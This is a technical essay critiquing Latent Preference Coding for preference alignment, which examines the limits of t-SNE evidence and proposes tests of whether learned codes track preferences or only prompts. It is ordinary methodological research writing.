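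Bose and colleagues also found that LoRe became more accurate for new users when given more of their choices. This gain could reflect each person's tastes, but the extra choices could also simply help LoRe find weights that suit almost everyone, because it fits a new user's weights without starting from the population's. RBD starts from the shared weights, so its few-shot test measures personal differences more cleanly. Running that test on the Reddit annotators would show whether their accuracy gains come from individual tastes.

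Part of this dispute doesn't apply to LPC, because its weights vary by prompt and GPT-4 supplied all its training preferences. Eldagla and colleagues' null result therefore doesn't count directly against LPC's codes, but an equivalent ablation would be simple to run on LPC. One could replace each prompt's mixture weights with the average over all prompts, leave the rest of the model unchanged and measure accuracy again. If accuracy stayed the same, the codebook would be acting as a single shared vector, whatever the individual codes seemed to represent.

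## What a t-SNE plot can show about the codes

Gong and colleagues use a t-SNE plot as evidence that different prompts receive different blends of codes. They drew 100 random prompts from each of UltraFeedback's six sources (TruthfulQA, FalseQA, Evol-Instruct, UltraChat, ShareGPT and FLAN) and passed them through the prior network of a Llama3-8B model trained with DPO. They then plotted the 600 resulting vectors z in two dimensions, with one colour per source. The points form several distinct groups. They explain this by saying that data from different sources "typically emphasize different preferences", and they count the plot as further support for the claim that LPC models the factors behind people's choices.

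This conclusion depends on inferring that groups on the plane are also groups among the vectors, and that the vectors differ because the preferences differ. The caption and the text about the plot omit the algorithm's main setting, called perplexity, and the random seed. They also include no second plot for comparison.

### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE comes from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It converts the distances between vectors into probabilities of being neighbours, then looks for positions on the plane that give similar probabilities. Let z_i be the blend for prompt i. The probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

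p(j|i) = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖z_i − z_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The bandwidth σ_i sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. If σ_i is 1 and three other prompts are at distances of 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

Users don't set the bandwidths directly. They choose a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each point should have:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

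In the example, the perplexity is about 1.7. Users typically set it between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the σ_i that gives each point the chosen perplexity. It then averages the two conditional probabilities for each pair and divides by the number of points, n, so that p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

On the plane, where point i has position u_i, the corresponding quantity is

q_ij = (1 + ‖u_i − u_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖u_k − u_l‖²)⁻¹

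This is a Student-t curve, which falls much more slowly with distance than the Gaussian curve used for the original vectors. The algorithm starts from random positions and moves the points to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The gradient for one point is

4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(u_i − u_j) / (1 + ‖u_i − u_j‖²)

Two points therefore attract each other when they are less similar in the plane than in the original data, and repel each other when they are more similar. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p_ij by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. This step, called early exaggeration, pulls natural clusters into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clusters can move past one another more easily. The objective has many local minima, so a different random start can produce a different map.

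The source labels play no part in the calculation. They only determine the colours, which matters later for judging the plot.

### Which errors cost little

The formula for the KL divergence contains negative terms, which makes it hard to see what any one error costs. But the p's and the q's each sum to one, so adding q_ij − p_ij to every term leaves the total unchanged. Each pair then contributes

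p log(p/q) − p + q

which is never negative. Suppose that two prompts are close neighbours, with p = 0.001, but the map puts them far apart, with q = 0.00001. This costs about 0.0036. The opposite error, showing two unrelated prompts as close neighbours, costs about 0.0009. As q shrinks, the cost of separating true neighbours grows without limit, while the cost of putting unrelated prompts together never exceeds q. The objective therefore gives priority to keeping neighbours together, although unrelated points that land close together still repel each other strongly.

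Long distances have almost no influence on the layout. Compared with a point at distance zero, a point five bandwidths away has a similarity of about 4 in a million, and one ten bandwidths away has a similarity of about 2 in 10²². Both are practically zero, so the algorithm does little to place the more distant point further out, and the gaps between clusters are a poor guide to how different the clusters are.

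Cluster sizes are unreliable for a different reason. If every distance within an isolated cluster shrank tenfold, the bandwidths found by the search would shrink tenfold too, and the neighbour probabilities would not change. A source whose prompts all get nearly identical blends can therefore cover as much of the map as one whose prompts get very different blends.

Even the empty space around clusters is partly a product of the method. In ten dimensions, 11 points can be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. Moderately distant points need more room than a plane has, and in t-SNE's predecessor they crowded into the centre. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the Student-t curve to spread them out. Leaving aside the normalising sums, similarity falls to half its maximum at 1.18 bandwidths in the original space and 1 unit on the map, and to 1% at 3.03 bandwidths and 9.95 units.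 A distance 2.6 times as long in the original space therefore becomes about ten times as long on the map.

### False and exaggerated clusters

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Distill, 2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran t-SNE on data whose structure they knew. They drew 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed dramatic clumps, but at 30 the points were spread almost evenly. In another test, one cluster was ten times as dispersed as the other, but both looked about the same size on the map. They also made three clusters of 50 points each, two close together and the third much further away. A perplexity of 50 showed this arrangement well, but when each cluster had 200 points, no perplexity they tried showed it well.

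Maps of real data can mislead in the same way. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original measurements with its 30 nearest neighbours on two-dimensional maps from t-SNE and UMAP, a related method. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets was consistently above 0.7, so a typical cell kept fewer than 14 of its 30 neighbours. Depending on how the data were prepared, UMAP also made cells from two groups of mouse embryos look more separate when they were well mixed in the original space, or well mixed when they were separate.

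Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a map doesn't reveal how strongly the original data cluster. They measure this with the silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the clusters are far apart for their size, and a score near 0 means they are barely separate. For any dataset with a positive score, Bergam and colleagues can construct another that has exactly the same set of possible t-SNE maps but a score as close to 0 as they like.

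The construction adds a constant C to every squared distance. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), so the factor cancels. If distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them, the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to about 10.05 and 10.44, which lowers the score to 0.04 but leaves the map unchanged. The order of each point's neighbours also stays the same, so the map still shows the clusters but not how strong the clustering is.

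This construction can't apply exactly to LPC. The mixture weights sum to one, so all blends of 32 codes lie in a space of at most 31 dimensions, and adding a constant to every squared distance among 600 points generally requires far more. But a simpler change has the same effect. Suppose that every prompt's mixture weights move towards the average weights until each deviation is a twentieth of its former size:

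new weights for prompt i = average weights + (weights for prompt i − average weights) / 20

These are still valid mixture weights. All distances between blends shrink by the same factor, and the bandwidths shrink with them, so the t-SNE map is identical. The plot therefore cannot show whether a codebook treats the six sources very differently or gives every prompt almost the same vector.

Random sampling could also produce clumps. Gong and colleagues do not state whether the plot uses random Gumbel-softmax weights or the prior network's probabilities. With random weights and a low temperature, the blends would gather around at most 32 points even if the codes had no meaning. However, if the draws were unrelated to the prompts, each clump would contain a mixture of colours.

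### Proofs about the best possible map

More recently, Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, studied the maps t-SNE would produce if its optimisation worked perfectly. They showed that if more than three points are all equally far from one another, the best two-dimensional map puts them all in the same place. Equal distances make all the similarities in the original data (the p's) equal, and the similarities in a two-dimensional map (the q's) can all be equal only if the points coincide. They also proved that nearly the same thing happens to random points on a high-dimensional sphere when the bandwidth is fixed.

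In practice, the algorithm stops at a local minimum, which can look quite different from the global minimum. Li and Mossel also considered a sphere with a thin band of points removed around the middle. Their simulations mostly supported the view that t-SNE separates the two halves but does not preserve the arrangement of points within each half. For LPC, this suggests that a division between sources is more trustworthy than the positions of individual prompts within a source.

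Linderman and Steinerberger proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters during early exaggeration, and *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026) gives a guarantee for a modified version when the number of clusters is fixed. But these results require assumptions about the data. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021), Yang, Chen and Corander found datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not separate, and cases where plots with better objective values showed the clusters less clearly. So even if two sources overlapped on Gong and colleagues' plot, their codes might still differ.

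Some of the general impossibility results barely constrain a plot this small. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for most possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and others far away grows with the number of points. But for 600 points with ten neighbours each, the paper's explicit lower bound is only about one dimension.

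### The case for trusting the groups

The best defence of t-SNE is that it should be judged on whether it preserves neighbourhoods, not distances. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reanalysed three of the datasets that Chari and Pachter had used. They found that more than 90% of a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map belonged to the same cell type, compared with less than 62% on a two-dimensional PCA plot. But fewer than 40% of a cell's neighbours on any map were also its neighbours in the original data.

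Many of the cell-type labels in those datasets came from clustering the same measurements, which could have favoured methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion. UltraFeedback doesn't have this problem, because its source labels record where each prompt came from.

The grouping by colour in Gong and colleagues' plot is fairly good evidence that z carries information about the source. t-SNE can make clumps out of noise, but it doesn't use the colours, so it cannot sort noise by source. With 100 prompts from each of six sources, a randomly chosen neighbour would come from the same source only 99/599, or about 17%, of the time. The plot's settings are unlikely to fully explain the grouping, and the main uncertainty is how much z differs between sources.

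Lause and colleagues recommend using such plots to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the original data. Gong and colleagues instead use theirs to confirm a hypothesis. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often do the same, in ways that may lead to false interpretations.

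### Even a perfect plot would only group prompts

Even if the map preserved every distance between blends exactly, it would still be a map of prompts. The prior network receives only the prompt, so two prompts can land in different places only because their text differs. A network could separate TruthfulQA's short questions from ShareGPT's conversations between people and a chatbot by their length and wording, without representing anything about which answers people prefer.

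Gong and colleagues attribute the pattern in the plot to the sources emphasising different preferences. They may be right, since truthfulness probably decides more choices in TruthfulQA than in ShareGPT. But the sources also differ in wording, and either difference would produce the same plot.

The plot also doesn't show what the codes do. t-SNE uses only the distances between blends, and rotating all 32 codes together preserves those distances, so the map would be the same. But the rotated blends would shift the model's last hidden state in different directions and so raise the probabilities of different words. A codebook that makes answers more cautious on some prompts and one that makes them less grammatical could have the same t-SNE map.

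The plot also does not show which codes a prompt uses. The prompts in a group of points might share one dominant code, or they might spread their weight over all 32 codes in a similar pattern. Readers would need the mixture weights to tell these cases apart.

### Displays of the weights themselves

The simplest alternative is a table of each code's average weight on each source's prompts, with one row per source and one column per code. For LPC, this would have 6 × 32 = 192 entries. The table should use the prior network's probabilities instead of random Gumbel-softmax draws and include the spread of weights within each source. If a code's weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 across 100 prompts, its average has a standard error of 0.01, so a difference of 0.2 between two sources would be clear.

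Two summary numbers would make such a table easier to read. The first is the effective number of codes on a prompt, which applies the effective-rank formula to the mixture weights and ranges from 1 to 32. The second measures how much the codes reveal about the source. It is the entropy of the weights averaged over all sources, minus the average entropy of each source's average weights. With two equally common sources, it ranges from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69.

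The following invented example has two codes and two sources. The flat codebook is the sharp codebook with every deviation from the average shrunk to a twentieth of its size.

| Codebook | Source A's average weights | Source B's average weights | Effective codes at these weights | Information about source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| Flat | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 2.0 | 0.001 |

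The two codebooks have the same t-SNE map but very different tables. But even sharply different weights have little effect if the code vectors are very short or nearly identical, so one should also report how far z typically lies from its average, as a fraction of the length of the hidden state that LPC adds it to.

Neighbour agreement tests the grouping without a map. For each prompt, it counts how many of the ten nearest prompts, by distance between blends, come from the same source. In Gong and colleagues' sample, about 17% would do so by chance. Repeating the count on the t-SNE map would show whether the map had exaggerated the grouping. A high count would not mean that the groups are far apart, because this measure, like t-SNE, ignores overall scale. Lause and colleagues found that maps of single cells matched or exceeded the original data on this kind of measure, and had much higher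 silhouette scores.

A PCA plot would suit LPC well. PCA drops directions without stretching the ones it keeps, so any gap between two sources on the plot is at least as wide in the original space. PCA also preserves weighted averages. Because each z is a weighted average of codes, one could mark the 32 codes on the same plot, and every prompt would fall within the outline they form. Prompts close to a corner would get most of their weight from the code there, while a tight cluster of prompts in the middle would show that z hardly varies between them.

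PCA would also be better at revealing a code that only a few prompts use, since those prompts could lie far from the rest. Bergam and colleagues compared PCA and t-SNE on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in. They also proved that no stationary t-SNE map can show a point as an extreme outlier, however extreme it is in the data.

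But two dimensions may leave out most of the variation, so a PCA plot should include the percentage of variance it covers. Groups that overlap on the plot may be separate in other directions, which is one reason t-SNE did so much better at showing cell types. Chari and Pachter also note that when points are all about equally far apart, PCA amounts to a random projection and can show structure that isn't there. For anyone who still prefers a nonlinear map, *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that shows where the map distorts distances.

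### Three plots for comparison

A t-SNE plot is evidence about preferences only if it looks different from plots of codes that have learned no preferences. Three comparisons would help, each with the same perplexities and several random starts. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend comparing perplexities because structure that is visible at one can be hidden at another.

One could plot the hidden states that the prior network takes as input for the same 600 prompts, preferably from the base model before any preference training. A language model's hidden states differ between a short trivia question and a long conversation, so the sources would probably form groups in this plot too. If the sources separated as clearly as they do in Gong and colleagues' plot, the grouping could come entirely from the base model. If they separated only in the plot of z, preference training must have added or amplified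 the distinction, but that distinction could still be one of topic.

A t-SNE plot can show the codes that LPC learns from shuffled labels. To make this plot, one would retrain LPC after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, without adding the marker that Gong and colleagues used in their label-flipping experiment. The labels would then contain no information about which answers people prefer, so any groups still visible in the plot would have to come from the prompts, the starting weights of the prior network or chance patterns in training.

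Training on shuffled labels might leave the mixture weights almost constant, and t-SNE would magnify the small differences that remained until they filled the map. The two plots could then look alike even if the codes trained on real labels varied a hundred times as much. Reporting the spread of z beside each plot would reveal this difference. It would also show if training on real preferences changed how strongly the codes respond to a prompt but not which prompts they group together.

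The last comparison would take prompts from a single source and colour each by the preference factor that seems to have decided the choice. One could estimate that factor roughly from UltraFeedback's separate ratings, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, by finding the rating on which the preferred answer leads by most and leaving out ties. A broad source such as UltraChat or ShareGPT would work better than TruthfulQA, where truthfulness probably decides most choices, so nearly every point would have the same colour.

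If the colours separated within one source, differences between sources could not explain the separation. This would be much closer to the evidence Gong and colleagues need, but topics also vary within a source, and ruling them out takes numerical tests that hold the topic fixed. If the colours were thoroughly mixed, the codes might still track preferences in a way that two dimensions don't show, so one would also check neighbour agreement in the original space. Some grouping by colour will appear by chance in a sample of 100 prompts. One could estimate how much by randomly reassigning the colours several times and comparing the results with the real colouring.

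## Whether codes track preferences or only prompts

When Latent Preference Coding (LPC) generates an answer, it computes its mixture weights from the prompt alone. If two people ask "Is my business plan any good?", and one wants blunt criticism while the other wants encouragement, the prior network gives both the same distribution over codes. Their sampled weights may differ because Gumbel-softmax adds random noise, but that noise doesn't depend on who is asking.

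Such a code can still represent which factor a prompt calls for. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the prompt affects choices only if it changes how much an answer's qualities count, because anything that adds equally to both answers' scores cancels out. For example, the ideal summary is shorter than the ideal story, so a code that marks summaries can be useful if it makes the model rank short answers higher.

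The codes can represent a person's taste only where it shows in the wording of the prompt. A doctor may ask in technical terms and prefer technical answers, but a patient who pasted in the same question would get the same codes.

The design also limits what any test can find, because the prior network computes its weights from the prompt's text. Once the full text is known, the weights add no information. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the codes track preferences instead of prompts. A better question is whether prompts that share a code also share a deciding factor more often than expected from their topics.

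### Latents inferred from a person's choices

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), Poddar and colleagues' method, can represent a user's taste because it infers the code z from several of that user's choices. An encoder turns each choice into a vector, an attention layer combines the vectors to produce a normal distribution, and the model draws z from that distribution. The reward model then takes a new answer and z and outputs a score.

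Poddar and colleagues tested this on simulated users built from UltraFeedback's ratings. In the two-user version, one user always prefers the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the dataset keeps only pairs where they disagree. If both users judge every pair, a model that isn't given the user's identity will be right for one user and wrong for the other on each pair. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 scored 49.8%, while VPL scored 74.8%. LPC would score about 50% on this test regardless of how good its codes were.

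A network that receives only the prompt can also represent taste if each user has a separate copy. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*, train a small prompt encoder for each user. The encoder's parameters hold the information about that person, so the same prompt can produce a different latent vector for each user. An earlier training stage ties the latents to the text by taking four answers to a prompt and training the model to make each one more probable under its own latent than under the other three. By the end of that stage, the correct latent's share of the probability was around 90%, against 25% by chance. LPC has one prior network for all users and no loss term that matches answers to latents in this way.

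### Latents that the model ignores

A model may not use the information it is given about a user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often suffers from posterior collapse. They measured collapse by counting active units, the dimensions of z whose average value varies noticeably between users. With four simulated users based on UltraFeedback, VPL had no active units on either of two Llama models at any of the three KL weights tested. Its accuracy was within 0.3 points of an ordinary reward model's.

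More surprisingly, in the two-user results, about 90% of VPL's units were active at the middle KL weight, yet its accuracy was almost the same as that of ordinary reward models (62.4% versus 62.3% on the smaller model, and 62.7% versus 62.6% on the larger one). So a latent can vary widely between users and still contribute almost nothing to predictions. The same could be true of codes whose weights vary widely between prompts.

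These figures are much lower than the 74.8% that Poddar and colleagues reported for two users. The test sets probably differ, because an ordinary reward model could not have scored 62% on a balanced set of pure disagreements. Kim and Kim also proposed a modified method that trains the encoder to give opposite latents to users who make opposite choices. It beat the ordinary reward model by about 1 point with two users and by 4.5 to 4.8 points with four, so the four-user data contained differences that VPL missed.

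Results on other data are mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that adding written user profiles raised VPL's accuracy by 4.43% on questions about art, which suggests that VPL's inferred latents lacked some information in the profiles. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal terms added nothing measurable for the real annotators they studied.

Kim and Kim suggest that collapse happens partly because the reward model receives the whole prompt and answer, and can predict most choices without z. This applies even more strongly to LPC, because its prior network only transforms the language model's own representation of the prompt, while VPL's latent contains information about the user that the current prompt lacks.

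### Latents that encode a person's topics

Even a latent inferred from someone's history may represent what they read or ask about rather than what they prefer. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a system that assigns news articles to categories. The system compresses six articles from a user's history into eight vectors, which it feeds to a frozen language model. The usual test substitutes another user's history and measures the drop in accuracy, but this changes the topics as well as the user.

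Accuracy was 79.4% with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random user's, a gap of 10.1 points. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the articles' category labels, the gap was still 8.7 points. They then built artificial histories from other users' articles, matching the original categories and staying close to the original text. Accuracy with the user's own history was only 0.9 points higher than with these. For users absent from training, accuracy with their own history was 0.65 points higher than with a similar user's, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

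The method transfers easily to LPC, although categorising news is a different task from choosing between answers. One could replace each prompt's mixture weights with those of a random prompt, then of a random prompt from the same source, and then of a prompt on nearly the same topic, measuring preference accuracy each time. If accuracy fell only in the first case, the weights would carry little information beyond the prompt's source.

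Romanova and colleagues also found that removing information after training can overstate how much it contributes. Hiding the history from a trained model made it 4.8 points worse, but a model trained without any history was only 2.3 points worse than the original. The original model had learned to rely on an input that it could largely have done without. Replacing LPC's weights with their average could exaggerate the codes' contribution in the same way, so the comparison should also include a model trained without codes.

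### Measuring association with the source held fixed

To say how closely codes follow factors, one needs a code and a deciding factor for each preference pair. The simplest choice of code is the one with the largest weight. Let n_kf be the number of pairs with code k and deciding factor f, out of n pairs in total. Purity labels each code with its most common factor and counts how often the label is right:

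purity = (1/n) Σ_k max_f n_kf

This purity measure counts every pair, whereas the expert purity in Wang and colleagues' work counts only those with the highest weights. This measure is easy to inflate. If accuracy is the deciding factor in 80% of choices, purity is at least 0.8 even for random codes, and if every prompt had its own code, purity would be 1.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the code C reduces uncertainty about the factor F:

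I(C; F) = Σ p(k, f) log₂ [ p(k, f) / (p(k) p(f)) ]

It is 0 when the two are independent, but in a finite sample it will be above 0 by chance. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the amount expected if someone shuffled the factor labels at random, E[I], and rescales the result so that perfect agreement gives 1:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½[H(C) + H(F)] − E[I])

H is the entropy of the codes or the factors. None of these measures takes the prompt's source S into account. Conditional mutual information does, by calculating the association separately within each source and then averaging:

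I(C; F | S) = Σ_s p(s) · I(C; F | S = s)

Suppose two sources have 100 prompts each. Accuracy decides 80% of the choices in source A, and warmth decides 80% in source B. The table shows how two invented codebooks might assign their codes.

| Source and deciding factor | Pairs | Codebook that marks sources (code 1 / code 2) | Codebook that tracks factors (code 1 / code 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accuracy | 80 | 80 / 0 | 64 / 16 |
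| A, warmth | 20 | 20 / 0 | 4 / 16 |
| B, accuracy | 20 | 0 / 20 | 16 / 4 |
| B, warmth | 80 | 0 / 80 | 16 / 64 |

Across both sources, each codebook uses code 1 for 80 of the 100 pairs that accuracy decided and for 20 of the 100 that warmth decided. Both codebooks therefore have a purity of 0.8, mutual information of about 0.28 bits and an AMI of about 0.28. A researcher who reported only these numbers could call code 1 "accuracy" in either codebook.

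Within source A, though, the first codebook always uses code 1, so the code gives no information about which factor decided a particular choice. Its conditional mutual information is 0. For the second codebook it is 0.18 bits, because in every source code 1 covers 80% of the pairs that accuracy decided and 20% of those that warmth decided.

Holding the source fixed is not enough if the source covers many topics. ShareGPT, for example, contains conversations about both programming and relationships, and a code could distinguish only those topics. One could use the base model's hidden states to group prompts by topic, then condition on topic as well as source. Each group has to be broad enough to contain several factors, because if each contains only one prompt, the result will be 0 for any codebook.

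Chance associations also look larger in small groups. With 32 equally common codes, four equally common factors and no real association, mutual information would be about 0.07 bits for 1,000 pairs but about 0.75 bits for 100 pairs, far more than in the worked example. To correct for this, one can shuffle the factor labels many times within each source and report how far the real mutual information exceeds the shuffled values. Using a few hundred pairs per source, or merging codes that are rarely active, would also help.

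### Labelling pairs by the factor that decided them

UltraFeedback's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following provide a rough label for each pair. Pairs with conflicting ratings are the most informative. If the preferred answer is more truthful but follows the instructions less well, truthfulness is a plausible reason for the choice. If it scores higher on every rating, there is little basis for singling out one quality as the reason.

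Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between the truthfulness and instruction-following ratings across UltraFeedback. If the differences between two answers' ratings have the same correlation, the arccosine formula given earlier implies that the two ratings conflict in about 28% of pairs. That would be about 280 of Gong and colleagues' 1,000 test pairs, or fewer after removing ties. Once these pairs are split across six sources, there are too few for a reliable estimate with 32 codes. The training set would supply more than 17,000 such pairs, but the results would need to be checked on unseen prompts.

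The label depends on the answers as well as the prompt, which limits how well LPC could do. Gong and colleagues drew each rejected answer at random from three candidates. The preferred answer might have beaten one candidate on truthfulness and another on helpfulness, but the prior network would give both pairs the same weights because it sees only the prompt.

Labelling all three possible pairs of responses for each prompt would measure this limit. If truthfulness decides two pairs and helpfulness decides the third, a code that depends only on the prompt can match at most two. A low association within sources would be a failure of the codes only if the deciding factor were reasonably stable for each prompt. If that factor changed from pair to pair, the assumption that what matters can be inferred from the prompt would be wrong.

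### Swapping the two answers

The posterior network receives the user's choice, so one can test whether its codes depend on that choice. Kim and Kim tested this in VPL with a toy dataset about pets. For each user, they invented another who made the opposite choice on every pair, then compared the encoder's outputs for the two. The outputs were almost identical in a run where the latent had collapsed. In a run without collapse, the mean of z changed sign and its variance stayed the same.

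The equivalent test for LPC swaps the two answers, putting the rejected one in the posterior network's first position and the preferred one in its second. The mixture weights cannot change sign, so if the codes represent preferences, the swap should shift weight to different codes, perhaps from one that favours detail to one that favours brevity. If the weights hardly change, the codes may depend on the prompt or on features the two answers share, rather than on which answer was preferred.

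A shift in the weights is harder to interpret, because swapping a pair puts a visibly worse answer in the position where the network has only received better ones. The weights might change simply because the input is unfamiliar. Pairs with nearly equal overall scores would give a fairer test, since either answer could plausibly have been preferred.

The KL term offers another check that requires no new inputs. Let q be the posterior network's distribution over codes for a pair, p the prior network's distribution for its prompt, and q̄ the average of q over all the pairs that the prompt could have. Then

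average KL(q ‖ p) = I(code; pair | prompt) + average KL(q̄ ‖ p)

Here "pair" means both answers and the choice between them. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the average KL is an upper limit on how much information the posterior's codes carry about the pair beyond what the prompt provides. If it were 0.01 bits at the end of training, the codes would describe almost nothing but the prompts, even in the network that receives the answers. A high value would mean that the codes also depend on the answers or the choice, but the prior network could not reproduce that part.

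### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Within a source, codes could be associated with deciding factors even before the model learns any preferences. Prompts that ask for facts look different from prompts that ask for comfort, and even an arbitrary grouping of hidden states may separate them to some extent. Repeating the measurement on codes retrained with shuffled labels, which would also serve as the comparison for the t-SNE plot, would show how much of the association comes from preference training. The deciding factors should still come from the original ratings, so that the two measurements differ only in what the codes could learn.

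If the conditional mutual information were 0.10 bits with real labels and 0.09 bits with shuffled labels, nearly all of it would come from how the networks sort prompts. If the shuffled value were 0.01 bits instead, most of the 0.10 bits would come from training on real preferences. Each condition needs several runs because LPC's mathematics scores varied so much between random seeds.

Shuffling destroys every preference, including those that differ between sources. A stricter comparison would keep the differences between sources and remove only the finer ones. For instance, one could relabel all TruthfulQA pairs using a fixed weighting that favours truthfulness, and all ShareGPT pairs using one that favours helpfulness, so that the prompt affects the labels only through its source. Codes trained on these labels could then be compared with codes trained on GPT-4's real judgements. If the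 latter were no more strongly associated with deciding factors within each source, there would be no evidence that they had learned finer preferences.

Probes can test whether a combination of codes reveals the deciding factor when no single code does. However, a probe may learn the answer by itself instead of finding it in the codes. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this, and Romanova and colleagues build on the idea. In the original version, every word gets a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task shows how much of its success reflects the representation.

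A useful control for preference codes shuffles the factor labels among prompts from the same source. This preserves the link between source and factor but removes any link between the factor and differences among prompts within a source. In the worked example, a probe that recognised only the source would score 80% on both real and shuffled labels. If a probe scored 86% on the real labels and 80% on the shuffled ones, the codes would contain some information about the deciding factor beyond the source. A second control would give each topic a random label. A high score there would show that the probe can recognise topics well enough to exploit any link between topic and factor.

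A linear probe has less room to memorise when it reads LPC's codes than when it reads ordinary hidden states. If the probe multiplies z by a vector w, the result is

w · z = Σ_k c_k (w · e_k)

so the probe only assigns one number to each of the 32 codes, even though z has thousands of entries. A probe on the full hidden state has thousands of numbers to adjust, and could fit random labels for several hundred prompts perfectly. Its accuracy would still be a helpful reference on unseen prompts. If it predicted the deciding factor well and the codes did not, LPC would have discarded the information that its codes are supposed to represent.

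### Factors that always come with one kind of prompt

All these tests need data in which different factors decided the choice on prompts of the same kind. If accuracy decided every choice about mathematics and no other choice, a code for accuracy and a code for mathematics would have the same weight on every training prompt and the same loss, so more such data could not distinguish them. A milder form of this problem may have affected the mixture-of-experts models whose experts mark task domains.

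Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the missing condition overlap, meaning that every combination of prompt type and objective has some chance of appearing in the data. To test its importance, they used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, with extra labels that judged each pair of responses by both standards. They told the models which standard applied and varied how often it matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, all three architectures had high accuracy on matched examples but just below 55% on unseen mismatched ones. Accuracy on mismatched examples rose as they added more of them to the training data.

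One of the architectures used adversarial training, which penalises a representation if a second network can predict the applicable standard from it. This helped considerably when the data contained some mismatched pairs, but it couldn't make up for having none. Using the same penalty in LPC to hide the source would add a risk. If truthfulness really does matter more in TruthfulQA, a code for truthfulness should reveal something about the source, so the penalty would discourage that code.

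Partial overlap can also lower accuracy in ways that an ordinary test set may not reveal. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labelled UltraFeedback pairs using a fixed mixture of truthfulness and instruction following, and varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar unseen pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. At a correlation of 0.6, close to UltraFeedback's own 0.63, the two accuracies were 67.8% and 59.7%.

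Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend changing how researchers collect preferences. When people write their own prompts and then judge the answers, their goals influence both, as with the doctor who asks in technical terms. Assigning prompts at random prevents people's goals from affecting which prompts they judge, and asking people to explain their choices can reveal what they wanted. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several settings may sometimes be enough.

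Random assignment alone would not help LPC, however. If people's goals had no connection with the prompts, the prior network could not predict which goal applied. LPC needs a cue that appears in the prompt but is independent of its topic. The special marker in the label-flipping experiment was such a cue, because Gong and colleagues flipped pairs at random. A natural request could replace the marker. One could add "just give me the facts" or "please be gentle" to randomly chosen prompts from every source, and have the annotators follow it. If a code's weight then rose with "just give me the facts" on questions about cooking, grief and algebra, the code could not be tracking any one of those topics.

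## Whether changing a code changes the answer as predicted

A code may have no effect on how cautious the answers are, even if its weight rises when caution decides the choice. Finding out what the code does requires setting its weight by hand and comparing the resulting answers. In Latent Preference Coding (LPC), Gong and colleagues add the codes so late in the network that simple algebra gives their immediate effect, so part of the outcome can be predicted without running the model.

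### What a code does to each word's score

To choose the next word, a language model multiplies its last hidden state h by a matrix W, called the output layer. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. (The units are really tokens, which include parts of words and punctuation, but whole words make simpler examples.) LPC adds its blend of codes, z, just before the output layer. Because W is linear,

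softmax(W(h + z)) = softmax(Wh + Wz)

The ordinary scores, Wh, change with every new word. The offsets, Wz, stay the same throughout an answer, because the model draws z once per prompt. They are also a weighted average of the offsets that belong to each code:

Wz = Σ_k c_k (W e_k)

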